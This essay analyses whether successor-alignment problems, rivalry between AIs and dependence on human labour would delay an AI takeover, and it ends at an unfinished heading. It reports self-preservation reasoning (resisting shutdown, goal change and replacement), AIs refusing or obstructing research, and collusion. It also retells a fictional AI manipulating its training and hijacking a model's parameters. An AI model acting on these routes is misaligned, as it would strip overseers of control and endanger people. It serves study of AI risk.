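# Would AI's control problems, rivalry between AIs, and dependence on human labour delay an AI takeover?

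## What an AI takeover is and what would count as delaying it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over the world's important decisions against human wishes, and humans cannot regain it. The idea entered policy debate fairly recently, after a long history in fiction. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, notes that in May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners in computer science, joined the heads of the three main AI companies in signing a statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority.

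Most of the argument since then has been about whether AI systems would attempt a takeover and whether they would win. A narrower question is how long they would have to wait. AI systems may struggle to control the stronger systems they build, rival AI systems may obstruct one another, and every AI system today runs on chips and electricity that human workers supply. Whether these constraints give humanity extra time depends a good deal on which event they are supposed to delay.

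### Takeover and loss of control

Officials mostly write about "loss of control", a wider term than takeover. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in the safety-engineering paper *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company that could not shut down one program for an afternoon would arguably meet that definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment that Bengio led, uses a stricter one, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency-response framework on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", because a response team can still act if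 recovery is possible.

Takeover is at the "impossible" end, and it also requires that AI systems hold the power that people have lost. If software runs out of control and neither people nor AI systems are in charge, that is a loss of control but not a takeover. The route can vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine safeguards.

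Some writers define takeover more narrowly. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to contain untrustworthy AI, reserves the word for misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. It excludes power gained through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* is about AI systems that could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The choice of definition affects when a takeover counts as having happened. If a coalition of AI systems ran most governments and companies and nobody could dislodge it, that would be a takeover on the definition used here, perhaps years before the coalition held "effectively all power".

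As of August 2026 no one had shown that existing systems could do any of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes AI systems that use limited abilities to undermine human control in certain scenarios. It treats this as evidence about component skills, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. It recommends continuous monitoring of systems with frontier-level hacking skills, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in case they become the basis for fully autonomous agents in cyberspace.

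### Why an AI system might seek power

AI developers do not write a system's goals in by hand. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Kraus (2025) explains that engineers usually arrange billions of numbers in a mathematical structure, and an algorithm adjusts them while processing trillions of words. Nobody can tell how the resulting system will behave by reading the numbers. The training target is also only a stand-in for what developers want. For example, training may optimise a model to predict the next word when its developers want it to give people accurate and helpful information, and those two aims only partly overlap (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

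A system is *misaligned* if it comes out of training with goals its makers did not intend and would reject. A system can fail at a task without being misaligned. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market, as its designer wants, but loses money because it was wrong about a share price. Carlsmith compares this failure to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misaligned behaviour, which looks competent, to an employee stealing money from the company.

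Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that nothing guarantees that a clever enough system would notice its goal was silly and drop it. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he holds that more or less any amount of that skill can go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. He allows exceptions at the edges, since a very dim system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long. The thesis is also only about which goals are possible, not which ones real training is likely to produce. On that question, Kraus fairly objects to the pessimists' analogy with evolution, because engineers, unlike evolution, can pause the process, test the result and change it.

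Bostrom's companion claim, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different goals have reasons to want the same few things. The sand-counter will count more sand if nobody turns it off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a later version with a different goal would leave the sand uncounted.

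More money, computing power and influence would presumably help the sand-counter too, which is how misalignment can lead to *power-seeking*. Carlsmith uses this term for active efforts to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend, because of a problem with the system's objectives. Not all misaligned behaviour qualifies. Suppose an AI runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity only to town A when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. People in town B may suffer badly, but the AI is not seeking power in Carlsmith's sense. It would be if it hacked into other computers to plan town A's supply better, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith expects power-seeking mainly from systems that make plans and understand what power over people would let them do.

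Carlsmith's full argument has six premises, and the fifth is that scattered power-seeking would lead to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. In 2021 he put the chance that all six would hold by 2070 at roughly 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. The three constraints matter mostly at the fifth premise. One can accept everything above about goals and motives and still think that a power-seeking AI would be unable to take over for a long time.

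### Losing control, dying, and no longer being needed

People who discuss AI takeover often fail to distinguish three outcomes that could happen years apart: humans lose control, humans die, and AI systems stop needing humans.

Sources disagree about whether an AI takeover would kill everyone. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI truly indifferent to people and other sentient life would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth, in which case losing control would almost always mean dying. Redwood Research agrees that such an AI would probably kill everyone as a by-product of industrial expansion, but doubts that the indifference would be total. Keeping humans alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so a very faint preference for human survival might be enough. Redwood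 Research estimates that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive in expectation, with about a 25 percent chance of literal extinction within 300 years. The author calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. A reader who replied put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, compared with the author's 85 percent or so, and that difference accounts for most of the disagreement between the two sides.

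People might also die before any takeover succeeds. Killing many people could make an attempt more likely to work, and failed attempts could also kill many. Redwood Research expects a higher share of deaths from the takeover itself if the AIs are less powerful, because weaker AIs would find it harder to secure their position without killing. Constraints that weaken an AI without deterring it could therefore make a takeover attempt deadlier.

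Another milestone is the point at which AI no longer needs people. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defined *self-sufficient AI* in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence as a population of AI systems, together with the machinery that sustains it, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Self-sufficiency harms nobody by itself, but it matters because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would stop running too. They might still kill everyone by mistake, or because their goal did not require them to last, but a system that aims to keep running has to wait until it is self-sufficient. Cotra does not think AI systems need to be self-sufficient to take control, and thinks it plausible that they could rule while people still did key physical work.

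### The three constraints

The *successor problem* is the difficulty an AI faces in making a stronger successor share its goals. The successor might be a new system or the same system after further training. Human developers cannot yet reliably give an AI the goals they intend, and an AI that builds a better AI may have the same problem. Salib argues that AIs would therefore avoid self-improvement. A successor with different goals would also not want to revert to the original, as he notes in a shorter version of the argument.

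Rivalry constrains an AI takeover because the first capable AI is unlikely to be the only one. In a *multipolar* world, where several AI systems or owners are powerful and none is dominant, an AI seeking sole control has to overcome other AIs as well as people. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, expects that AI systems will eventually do most of the monitoring of other AI systems and much of law enforcement. How much protection this gives depends on whether the systems check one another or *collude*, meaning that they cooperate against the interests of the people who deploy them.

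Finally, AI depends on human physical labour. People mine the quartz, run the chip factories, repair the power plants and replace the cables, and an AI needs them to keep doing so until it has machines that can do all of this work. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about how long this dependence will last.

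### What "delay" can mean

In the simplest kind of delay, an AI that expects a takeover attempt to fail waits until its chances improve, but from outside it looks the same as an AI with no such plans. Cold Takes compares the situation to a civil war, in which a rebellious population mostly avoids doomed local attacks until it sees a real opening. Waiting does delay the attempt by years, but the AI may be better prepared when it acts.

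A takeover could also be delayed because an attempt comes on time but goes badly. If rivals resist, or power stations stop because their staff have left, a seizure of power that might have taken a week could take years or fail. A failure of this kind could alert everyone, but it could also teach AIs to hide their misbehaviour. Christiano considers it unclear whether penalising an AI for a small piece of misbehaviour would train it to behave or to make sure no human ever finds out.

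A constraint might also delay extinction without delaying the takeover. People would have lost control but would stay alive because the AI systems needed workers. The delay would still have some value for them, particularly if they recovered some power in the meantime, though the strict definition of takeover rules out such a recovery.

Which of these a constraint achieves depends on a simple rule: it delays an outcome only if that outcome has to wait for it. Suppose that replacing human labour takes ten years and solving the successor problem takes three, and that work on both starts today and proceeds in parallel. An outcome that needs both waits ten years. An outcome that needs only a trustworthy successor waits three, and one that needs neither does not wait at all. Nothing waits thirteen years, unless work on one problem cannot begin until the other is out of the way (say, because only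 the successor is able to design the robots). For parallel work the wait is the maximum of the separate waits:

T = max(t₁, t₂, …)

So if someone solved the successor problem overnight, an outcome that needed both would still be ten years off.

If AI systems could take over by several routes, the quickest one sets the date, and obstacles on slower routes don't delay it. For example, if they could staff their power plants with robots in ten years, or with bribed or frightened people next year, they would have to wait only one year. Planned Obsolescence raises the possibility that AI systems could reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing humans into building the infrastructure for them.

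The other refinement, by contrast, increases the estimated delay. Because the waits are uncertain, a constraint with a short average wait can still add to the total. Suppose the labour problem still takes exactly ten years, but the successor problem takes one year with probability 6/7 and fifteen years with probability 1/7, which still averages three. An outcome that needs both problems solved then takes ten years most of the time and fifteen years occasionally, or about 10.7 years on average. The chance that the successor problem takes longer than the labour problem therefore adds eight or nine months to the average delay, much less than three years.

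Delay is also different from prevention. A constraint prevents an outcome if nobody ever removes it and there is no way around it. Lee leaves open the possibility that machines never fully replace human workers, but even that would prevent only outcomes that require full replacement. Where a constraint only delays an outcome, people have to use the delay to prevent it, for example by learning to build AI systems that do not seek power or by deciding not to build the dangerous ones. In Christiano's optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could still take over, but people waited to create that situation until they had good reason to think the systems would not try.

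Kraus suggests that a delay could give people time to respond, since visible disruption might lead to regulation and researchers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares object that tests on an AI too weak to kill everyone reveal little about one that could. Kraus replies that they never establish such a clean break between the two. That seems right, but it does not show that the transition will be smooth. The usefulness of a delay also depends on its length. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years, so six extra months might be useful to a research team but nearly useless to a parliament. AI companies may also use the time for something other than safety. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra in October 2025 for the 80,000 Hours Podcast,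 reports that the companies planned to direct their AI systems' labour toward safety work at the critical moment, but that none had committed any particular share of it, and that competition could prove irresistible once AI was improving AI.

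## Why an AI might decline to build a stronger successor

Those who expect AI systems to improve themselves usually reason that greater ability helps with nearly any goal. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any person could design an even better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

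Salib accepts most of the premises behind this view but draws the opposite conclusion, because a stronger AI with different goals would threaten its maker, whether human or AI. He first posted the paper in May 2023, and the legal-affairs outlet Lawfare published it a year later. He uses words such as "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act, so his argument does not depend on whether AIs have feelings.

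### Copying the objective does not copy the goal

Salib starts with an example in which an AI that makes paper clips makes the same mistake as a careless human developer. It builds a more powerful AI and tells it to collect the world's steel. The steel AI starts to dismantle the hardware that the paper-clip AI runs on, and when the paper-clip AI tries to disable it, the steel AI destroys the paper-clip AI.

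An AI might align its successor more easily than humans could, by giving it the AI's own *objective function*, the formula that scores a system during training. Human aims are hard to write down precisely, but an objective function is code, which an AI could in principle copy. Salib points out that if the AI's goal is to make paper clips, the copied formula may reward each system only for the clips it makes itself. The two systems would then compete for metal, and the successor would be the better competitor.

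An AI could try to avoid conflict with its successor by sharing one objective with it, so that the same piece of code, running on the same hardware, produces the score for both. Or it could retrain itself under its existing objective and so become the successor. Salib grants that no human can tie an AI to themselves this closely. He thinks the method would still fail because of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns in training to pursue something that accompanied the intended goal but differs from it.

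He describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest took one key, and the AI earned reward only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so picking up every key helped it earn more reward. The researchers then moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. It still collected all of them before opening the last chest. It had apparently come to value keys at least as much as chests.

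Salib's other example is human evolution. Natural selection favours people who leave more descendants, but people came to want food and sex. Learning about Darwin did not change this. Few people would agree to starve to death to guarantee that their descendants would be 20 percent more fertile.

The same thing could happen twice in the paper-clip factory, leaving an AI and its successor with different goals even though both were trained on the same objective. Suppose the first AI earned its rewards by bending metal into clips, and came to value bending. Its successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is more efficient, and comes to value casting. The successor scores higher, but from the first AI's point of view it wastes metal that should be bent.

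The first AI cannot simply copy its real goal into a successor, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers, called parameters, rather than written in a line of code. To copy it, the AI would have to understand its own parameters, which is one of the main problems human researchers have yet to solve. Salib concludes that aligning a successor, meaning making it share its maker's goals, is about as hard for an AI as for people.

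He offers three reasons to think that misgeneralization is the normal result for capable systems. Many goals correlate with the rewarded one, so a system will probably learn one of those first, and later training builds on it. A concrete goal is also easier to plan around. A person can decide what to do in the morning by thinking about breakfast, but hardly by thinking about great-grandchildren. Finally, developers discard systems that tamper with their own scores, which selects against systems whose goal is the score itself.

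These are good reasons to expect some gap between a system's objective and its goals, but weaker reasons to expect an AI's goals to end up far from its successor's. The point about later training building on early goals even suggests the opposite. If the bending AI continues its own training, it begins with an established preference for bending, and on Salib's account such preferences tend to persist. The casting example is more convincing for a successor trained from scratch than for one made by slightly changing its maker's parameters.

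### Exact copies, faster chips and small steps

The simplest way for an AI to keep its goal would be to make millions of exact copies of itself and put them to work. Salib replies that large groups, such as corporations and governments, often behave in ways their members did not intend. He also argues that the copies might be rivals. If the AI's goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, each copy would aim to do the bending itself. He expects such goals by default, because training usually has to reward a system for its own actions, not those of others.

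The claim about rivalry needs more support than Salib gives it. Rewarding a system for its own actions does not determine what the system will count as itself. During training, developers can run many instances of a model at once and combine what they learn in one set of parameters. The resulting system might want its own running instance to bend metal, want any instance of the same model to bend metal, or just want metal bent. All three goals would have earned the same rewards in training, but only the first makes the copies rivals. The AI in Salib's main example has one of the other two goals. It objects to its successor because the successor casts metal, and it would not object to a copy that bends metal.

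Even copies with self-referring goals would be less dangerous than a stronger successor, because an exact copy would be no more skilled than the original. The original could give each copy limited resources, delete it when its task was finished and forbid it to copy itself further. A copy with such goals would have some reason to resist deletion, so some risk would remain. But Salib suggests elsewhere in the paper that an AI could partly infer the plans of an exact copy, which should make it easier for copies to cooperate.

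Salib's comparison with corporations is more convincing. Copies that have seen different information could reach different conclusions and interfere with one another's work, even if they all wanted the same thing. That would make them less efficient, but not normally a threat to the original. Copying could still bring large gains. In a footnote, he says that if humans let millions of human-level AIs coordinate freely, together they might simulate superintelligence. An AI able to copy itself could exceed human-level ability in the same way, without having to trust anything cleverer than itself.

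Salib treats faster hardware as a fairly low-risk improvement, but sees two limits on it. The AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which would give people a chance to notice. Great speed might also change the AI's priorities. He borrows Bostrom's example of a simulated human brain that runs so fast it would struggle to deal with the slow physical world and would approach problems differently from the person it was copied from.

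The AI needs the factory only if it has to make its own chips, and not if it can rent more computing power or its developers upgrade the data centre anyway. A change in its priorities seems unlikely at twice normal speed, since a faster chip leaves the AI's parameters as they were, but seems possible at a thousand times normal speed. Better tools and more information can also make a system more capable without retraining. Nobody knows how far an AI could improve by such means, and Salib's argument is strongest if they stop yielding improvements early.

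An AI could also improve in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, suggests that AIs with roughly human abilities might first build a slightly more capable successor that could still be trusted. Such an AI might test the successor in a closed environment, compare the successor's choices with its own, and delete the successor if they differed too much. It would have to finish these checks before releasing the successor.

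In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Salib allowed that an AI might be able to predict a change in its goals just before it happened and stop in time, but he doubted that it could do so without understanding its own parameters. Small errors would also add up. If each step had an independent 99 percent chance of preserving the AI's goals, the chance of preserving them through twenty steps would be about 82 percent. At 95 percent per step, it would be about 36 percent. Later generations would not correct the drift, because each would judge its successor by its own goals rather than the original AI's.

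### Which ability comes first

In Salib's account, whether an AI holds back depends on which of three abilities it has: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning a stronger system with its own goals. An AI that could improve itself but did not see the risk would go ahead. So would one that had already solved alignment, because it would have nothing to fear. Salib considers the six orders in which these abilities could appear. He rates how dangerous each order would be to humans, then rates it again assuming that order is likely.

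| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger at first sight | Danger if the order is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-improvement, risk awareness, alignment | Improves, then pauses until it solves alignment | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| 2. Self-improvement, alignment, risk awareness | Improves without pausing | High | Low |
| 3. Risk awareness, self-improvement, alignment | Waits until it can improve itself and align the result | Low | Low |
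| 4. Risk awareness, alignment, self-improvement | Waits until it can improve itself and align the result | Low | Low |
| 5. Alignment, risk awareness, self-improvement | Improves without pausing | High | Low |
| 6. Alignment, self-improvement, risk awareness | Improves without pausing | High | Low |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier abilities should generally appear before harder ones. To recognise the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also has to know that it is an AI and be able to push machine learning beyond the state of the art. Alignment comes last because an aligned system is only one of many capable systems that an AI could build, so anyone looking for it would probably find many ways to build unaligned systems first.

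Human experience fits this ranking. Most people can understand the idea of AI risk in the plot of *Terminator 2*, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. When Salib was writing, GPT-4 could explain the argument for AI risk, including the risk that one AI poses to another, but it did not seem very good at machine-learning research.

In orders 4, 5 and 6 of the table, an AI solves alignment before it learns to improve itself. This is likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI. In that case humans, who can already improve AI, would presumably solve alignment soon. In orders 2, 5 and 6, alignment comes before any awareness of risk, so it would have to arise without anyone aiming at it, perhaps because any sufficiently intelligent system discovers the same moral truths and adopts them.

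The possibility of alignment without awareness is weak reassurance, because it helps only if those moral truths happen to suit humans. Salib mentions a worse possibility, that a new system might automatically take on its builder's values, so that misaligned AIs would produce successors loyal to them. He dismisses this because he cannot think of a mechanism. One candidate is training a successor to imitate its maker's behaviour, although imitation may not carry over to situations the maker never faced.

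Salib predicts from the third order that AIs' progress will level off for a time when they reach roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". By human level he means about as good as an average person at every mental task. AIs at that level will be able to see the danger but not remove it. Humans and AIs would then be working on equally hard problems with similar abilities, and humans would have a real chance of finishing first. If they did, they could align the existing AIs, and those AIs would build only successors that served human interests. Salib was more cautious on a Lawfare podcast, where he said that the danger from self-improvement would be "somewhat lower" if awareness of the risk came first.

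GPT-4's explanations show that it could reproduce the argument, but neither they nor the ranking show that the argument would affect its choices. Human developers also understand the argument and build stronger AI anyway, which Salib attributes partly to competition between them. He suggests that AIs might cooperate better and resist improvement together.

The claim that self-improvement requires awareness of risk also depends on what counts as self-improvement. The claim is plausible for an AI that tries to become more capable to further its own goals. But an AI that does machine-learning research because that is its job does not need to consider whose goals the resulting system will have. Salib excludes such tool-like systems from his claim and warns that they are a serious danger. The plateau therefore depends on research AIs behaving like agents that protect their own goals.

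### What formal models add

The economist Gans reached a similar conclusion years earlier in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The paper models a "jungle" economy in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one at no cost, and agents cannot band together. A paper-clip AI starts with no strength. Gans assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

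Under these assumptions, the paper-clip AI never switches on a power-seeking AI, because the power-seeker would become stronger than its maker and spend every resource on becoming stronger still. The paper-clip AI would end up with no paper clips, when it could have had some by leaving the power-seeker off.

Salib objects that the model allows improvement only through narrow secondary AIs and rules out a solution to alignment. Gans does argue for the second assumption. Suppose the paper-clip AI told the power-seeker to hand over its resources and then stop. The power-seeker could never be certain that nobody would need it again. If being switched off is irreversible, even a small doubt gives it a reason to keep running and gather more power. But this argument assumes that the paper-clip AI cannot build a system that is content to stop, which is much of what is in dispute. Gans also concedes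 that the result fails for an integrated AI that could improve itself and still commit to its original goal, and he leaves open whether such an AI is possible.

The model also supports a narrower conclusion than Salib's. Gans's paper-clip AI switches on research AIs because, in the model, they have no power to seize anything. Research could therefore continue to progress without a plateau. In practice, it looks doubtful that research ability can be separated from the power to seize things, since an AI that is excellent at computer research would probably also be good at breaking into computers. Gans's paper appeared in *AI & Society* in 2026. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a VoxEU column for general readers, he says the greater risk is a human who creates an AI with the goal of acquiring power.

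In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss robust delegation, the more general problem of how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. The agent cannot predict everything the successor will do, because if it could, it would not need the successor.

An agent might let its successor take any action that the successor can prove to be safe. To approve that rule in advance, the agent has to believe that whatever the successor proves is true. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent proof system of ordinary strength cannot show that everything it proves is true. An agent that insists on proof can therefore vouch for a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but not for one that reasons in the same system or a stronger one. An agent that settled for strong evidence could still approve a stronger successor, much as people rely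 on evidence when they appoint a new manager.

An agent might also lose its goals without ever facing a clear decision about them. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent that foresees the effects of changing itself, and judges them by its current goals, will preserve those goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this protection disappears if the agent chooses slightly imperfectly. In their model the agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, and it values a reward one step later at a fraction γ of the same reward now. It may pick any action whose value is within ε of the best. The expected loss at step t, compared with keeping the original policy, can then grow as large as

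min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

The second term is the most that any future can be worth, so in the worst case the agent eventually loses everything.

Suppose, for illustration, that the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent tolerates losses of up to ε = 0.01. The best possible future is worth 10. If a change to the agent's own code would ruin every step from the 67th onward, the loss as valued at the first step is 10 × 0.9^66, or a little under 0.01. The agent might therefore accept the change as a negligible mistake, even though at step 67 its original goal would count everything that remained as worthless.

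Tětek and colleagues find no such growing decline in agents that always choose the best action but have slightly wrong beliefs or goals. The decline they do find is a worst case, and it assumes that the agent can change itself without limit and that no human corrects it. Within those limits, it supports Salib's premise that goals are hard to preserve, but not his conclusion that an AI would hold back, because an agent that sometimes fails to choose the best action drifts away from its goals while thinking that each change is nearly harmless. The paper leaves open whether an agent that could reason about its own imperfection would be more reluctant to modify itself, as Salib's argument requires.

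### How a fictional AI handles the problem

Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story in which Sable, an AI built by a company called Galvanic, causes human extinction. They say in *One Extinction Scenario*, a page on the book's website, that the story is not a prediction. The story is still useful because it shows how two people who expect AIs to improve themselves imagine an AI might avoid the successor problem.

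AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the book's scenario with its own video version and quotes relevant passages from the book. Sable, an AI, knows that its developer, Galvanic, will train it further the next day on its answers to a set of mathematics problems. While solving some of the problems, it repeats the thoughts it wants its future self to have, so that the training will reinforce them along with the correct answers. When Galvanic later wants to make a smaller model, Sable-mini, instances of Sable break into the company's systems and replace the new model's parameters with the ones Sable wants. Sable also builds versions of itself that are smarter in one field, such as biomedicine, but "lobotomized so as to follow orders".

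Sable never has to trust a stronger, general-purpose successor in these passages. During training that it did not choose, it protects its goals. It also controls a smaller model and gets extra skill from specialists that it has deliberately crippled. In the book, it performs better the more machines it runs on and can think as a single mind across 200,000 chips. The specialists contrast with Gans's model, in which an AI that specialises in gaining power is bound to turn on its maker.

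A story cannot show that these methods would work. Choosing the right parameters for Sable-mini would require much of the understanding that Salib says AIs will lack at first. But the story describes a route to takeover that does not depend on a stronger successor that the AI can trust. If such a route is available, even a strong reluctance to build a successor would not delay a takeover.

### How sure an AI would have to be

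Salib's argument shows that building an unreliable successor has a downside for an AI. Comparing this downside with those of the alternatives helps show whether it is large enough to stop the AI from building one. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose that continuing to run unchanged is worth 1 to an AI. A successor that shares its goals is worth 10, because it would achieve far more of what the AI wants. Every other outcome is worth 0, including a successor with different goals and replacement by a model that the developers build. Let p be the chance that a successor the AI builds would share its goals, and q the chance that the developers will replace the AI if it builds nothing.

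If the AI builds, it can expect 10p. If it declines, it can expect 1 − q. It therefore builds if

p > (1 − q) / 10

An AI that faces no risk of replacement builds a stronger successor if it is more than 10 percent sure that the successor won't betray it. If the AI has an 80 percent chance of being replaced, that threshold falls to 2 percent. Such an AI may build a successor even if it agrees with Salib that the successor will almost certainly betray it, because its own prospects are so poor. Salib notes that developers are likely to stop running obsolete models, which is a reason to think the chance of replacement may be high.

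The result depends heavily on how much the AI has to gain. If a loyal successor were worth 2 instead of 10, the thresholds would be 50 percent with no risk of replacement and 10 percent with an 80 percent risk. An AI that was fairly content with its situation or whose goal was modest and nearly complete would be much more cautious than one that wanted to fill the galaxy with paper clips.

The assumption that replacement is worth nothing also matters. The developers' next model might happen to share the old one's goals, particularly if they train it in a similar way. Call the chance of that r. Declining is then worth (1 − q) + 10qr, and the AI builds only if

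p > (1 − q) / 10 + qr

With q at 80 percent and r at 5 percent, the threshold rises from 2 percent to 6 percent. If the AI is no better than its developers at passing on its goals, so that p equals r, the threshold returns to 10 percent for any q below 100 percent. The threat of replacement therefore gives an AI more reason to build a successor only if it expects to pass on its goals more reliably than its developers would by accident.

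## Whether that reluctance would stop stronger AI from being built

Even an AI that firmly preferred not to have a successor might still get one. Companies decide which models to train, and they do not need an existing model's consent. If a model declined to help, its developer could retrain it until it complied, give the work to a different model, or go back to having people do it. Salib concedes that humans could waste the plateau he predicts by pushing AI past human level themselves. He expects the resulting systems to solve alignment before people do and then build still stronger ones that do not serve human interests. In that case, the first AIs' reluctance would not have caused any delay.

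OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an unintended example of how easily a company can work around the loss of one model. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its strongest model, because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59 percent, while computing power for other models rose by 17 percent, making up for about 85 percent of the loss. These figures cover the models OpenAI was training, not the ones helping with the research, but they suggest that a laboratory soon moves freed resources to other work.

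An AI's reluctance would therefore delay stronger AI only if developers depended on the reluctant systems, or if those systems could obstruct work that people continued without them.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September 2026. Anthropic's main figure is that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale from the research nonprofit Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

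More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5. The share at AL4 had risen very fast, from less than 1 percent in February according to Mint, or from 1 percent in March according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. About 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

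OpenAI instead added up how long its agents ran and divided by a standard eight-hour day. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 of these agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

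OpenAI says these results meet its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor without people.

Both companies are reporting on themselves, and both have products to sell. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on this subject comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Outsiders sometimes get a closer look. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, and cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic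 used. It also criticises the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

Standard benchmarks do not fill the gap, because they test models in isolation, which may not reflect what happens in a laboratory. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking other quantities, such as the share of the research budget spent on capital instead of labour. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work, and whether human oversight keeps pace.

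### What a refusal would cost

If the figures are roughly right, AIs that simply refused to help could at most slow research to the speed people could manage alone.

That speed-up is limited by whatever AI does not do, a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into it: Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. If AI takes over a fraction f of the work, measured by the time people would need for it, and does that part k times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

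1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

For illustration, let AI work ten times as fast as people. If it does half the work, research goes about 1.8 times as fast, and a project that takes one year with willing AIs takes 1.8 years without them. If it does nine-tenths, the same project takes 5.3 years without them. A refusal is therefore a modest nuisance early on and a serious one when automation is nearly complete. (Anthropic's 26 percent cannot simply go into the formula, because it is a share of the work now under way, some of which people might never have attempted alone.)

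The formula leaves out some things that would lessen the slowdown if the AIs stopped working. Computing power, for example, also limits research and would still be available. On the other hand, people who have handed over a task may struggle to take it back. Attendance has fallen at the office hours where OpenAI teams help researchers with faulty experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. If that trend continued for years, falling back on human labour would be slower than the formula implies.

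Open refusal is also easy for the developer to notice, and the developer could respond by training the next version on examples of compliance, much as it trains models to follow other instructions. A reluctant AI might do better by advising against building the next model. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever overrule an opaque AI system that labelled the defendant high-risk, and thinks people would find it hard to push back against a superhuman AI's arguments. He worries that such an AI would persuade people to let self-improvement continue. People might also defer to an AI that honestly argued that the next model was too dangerous to build. But human experts already make that argument and companies carry on, so the AI would have to be more persuasive than those experts.

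### Whether AIs could resist together

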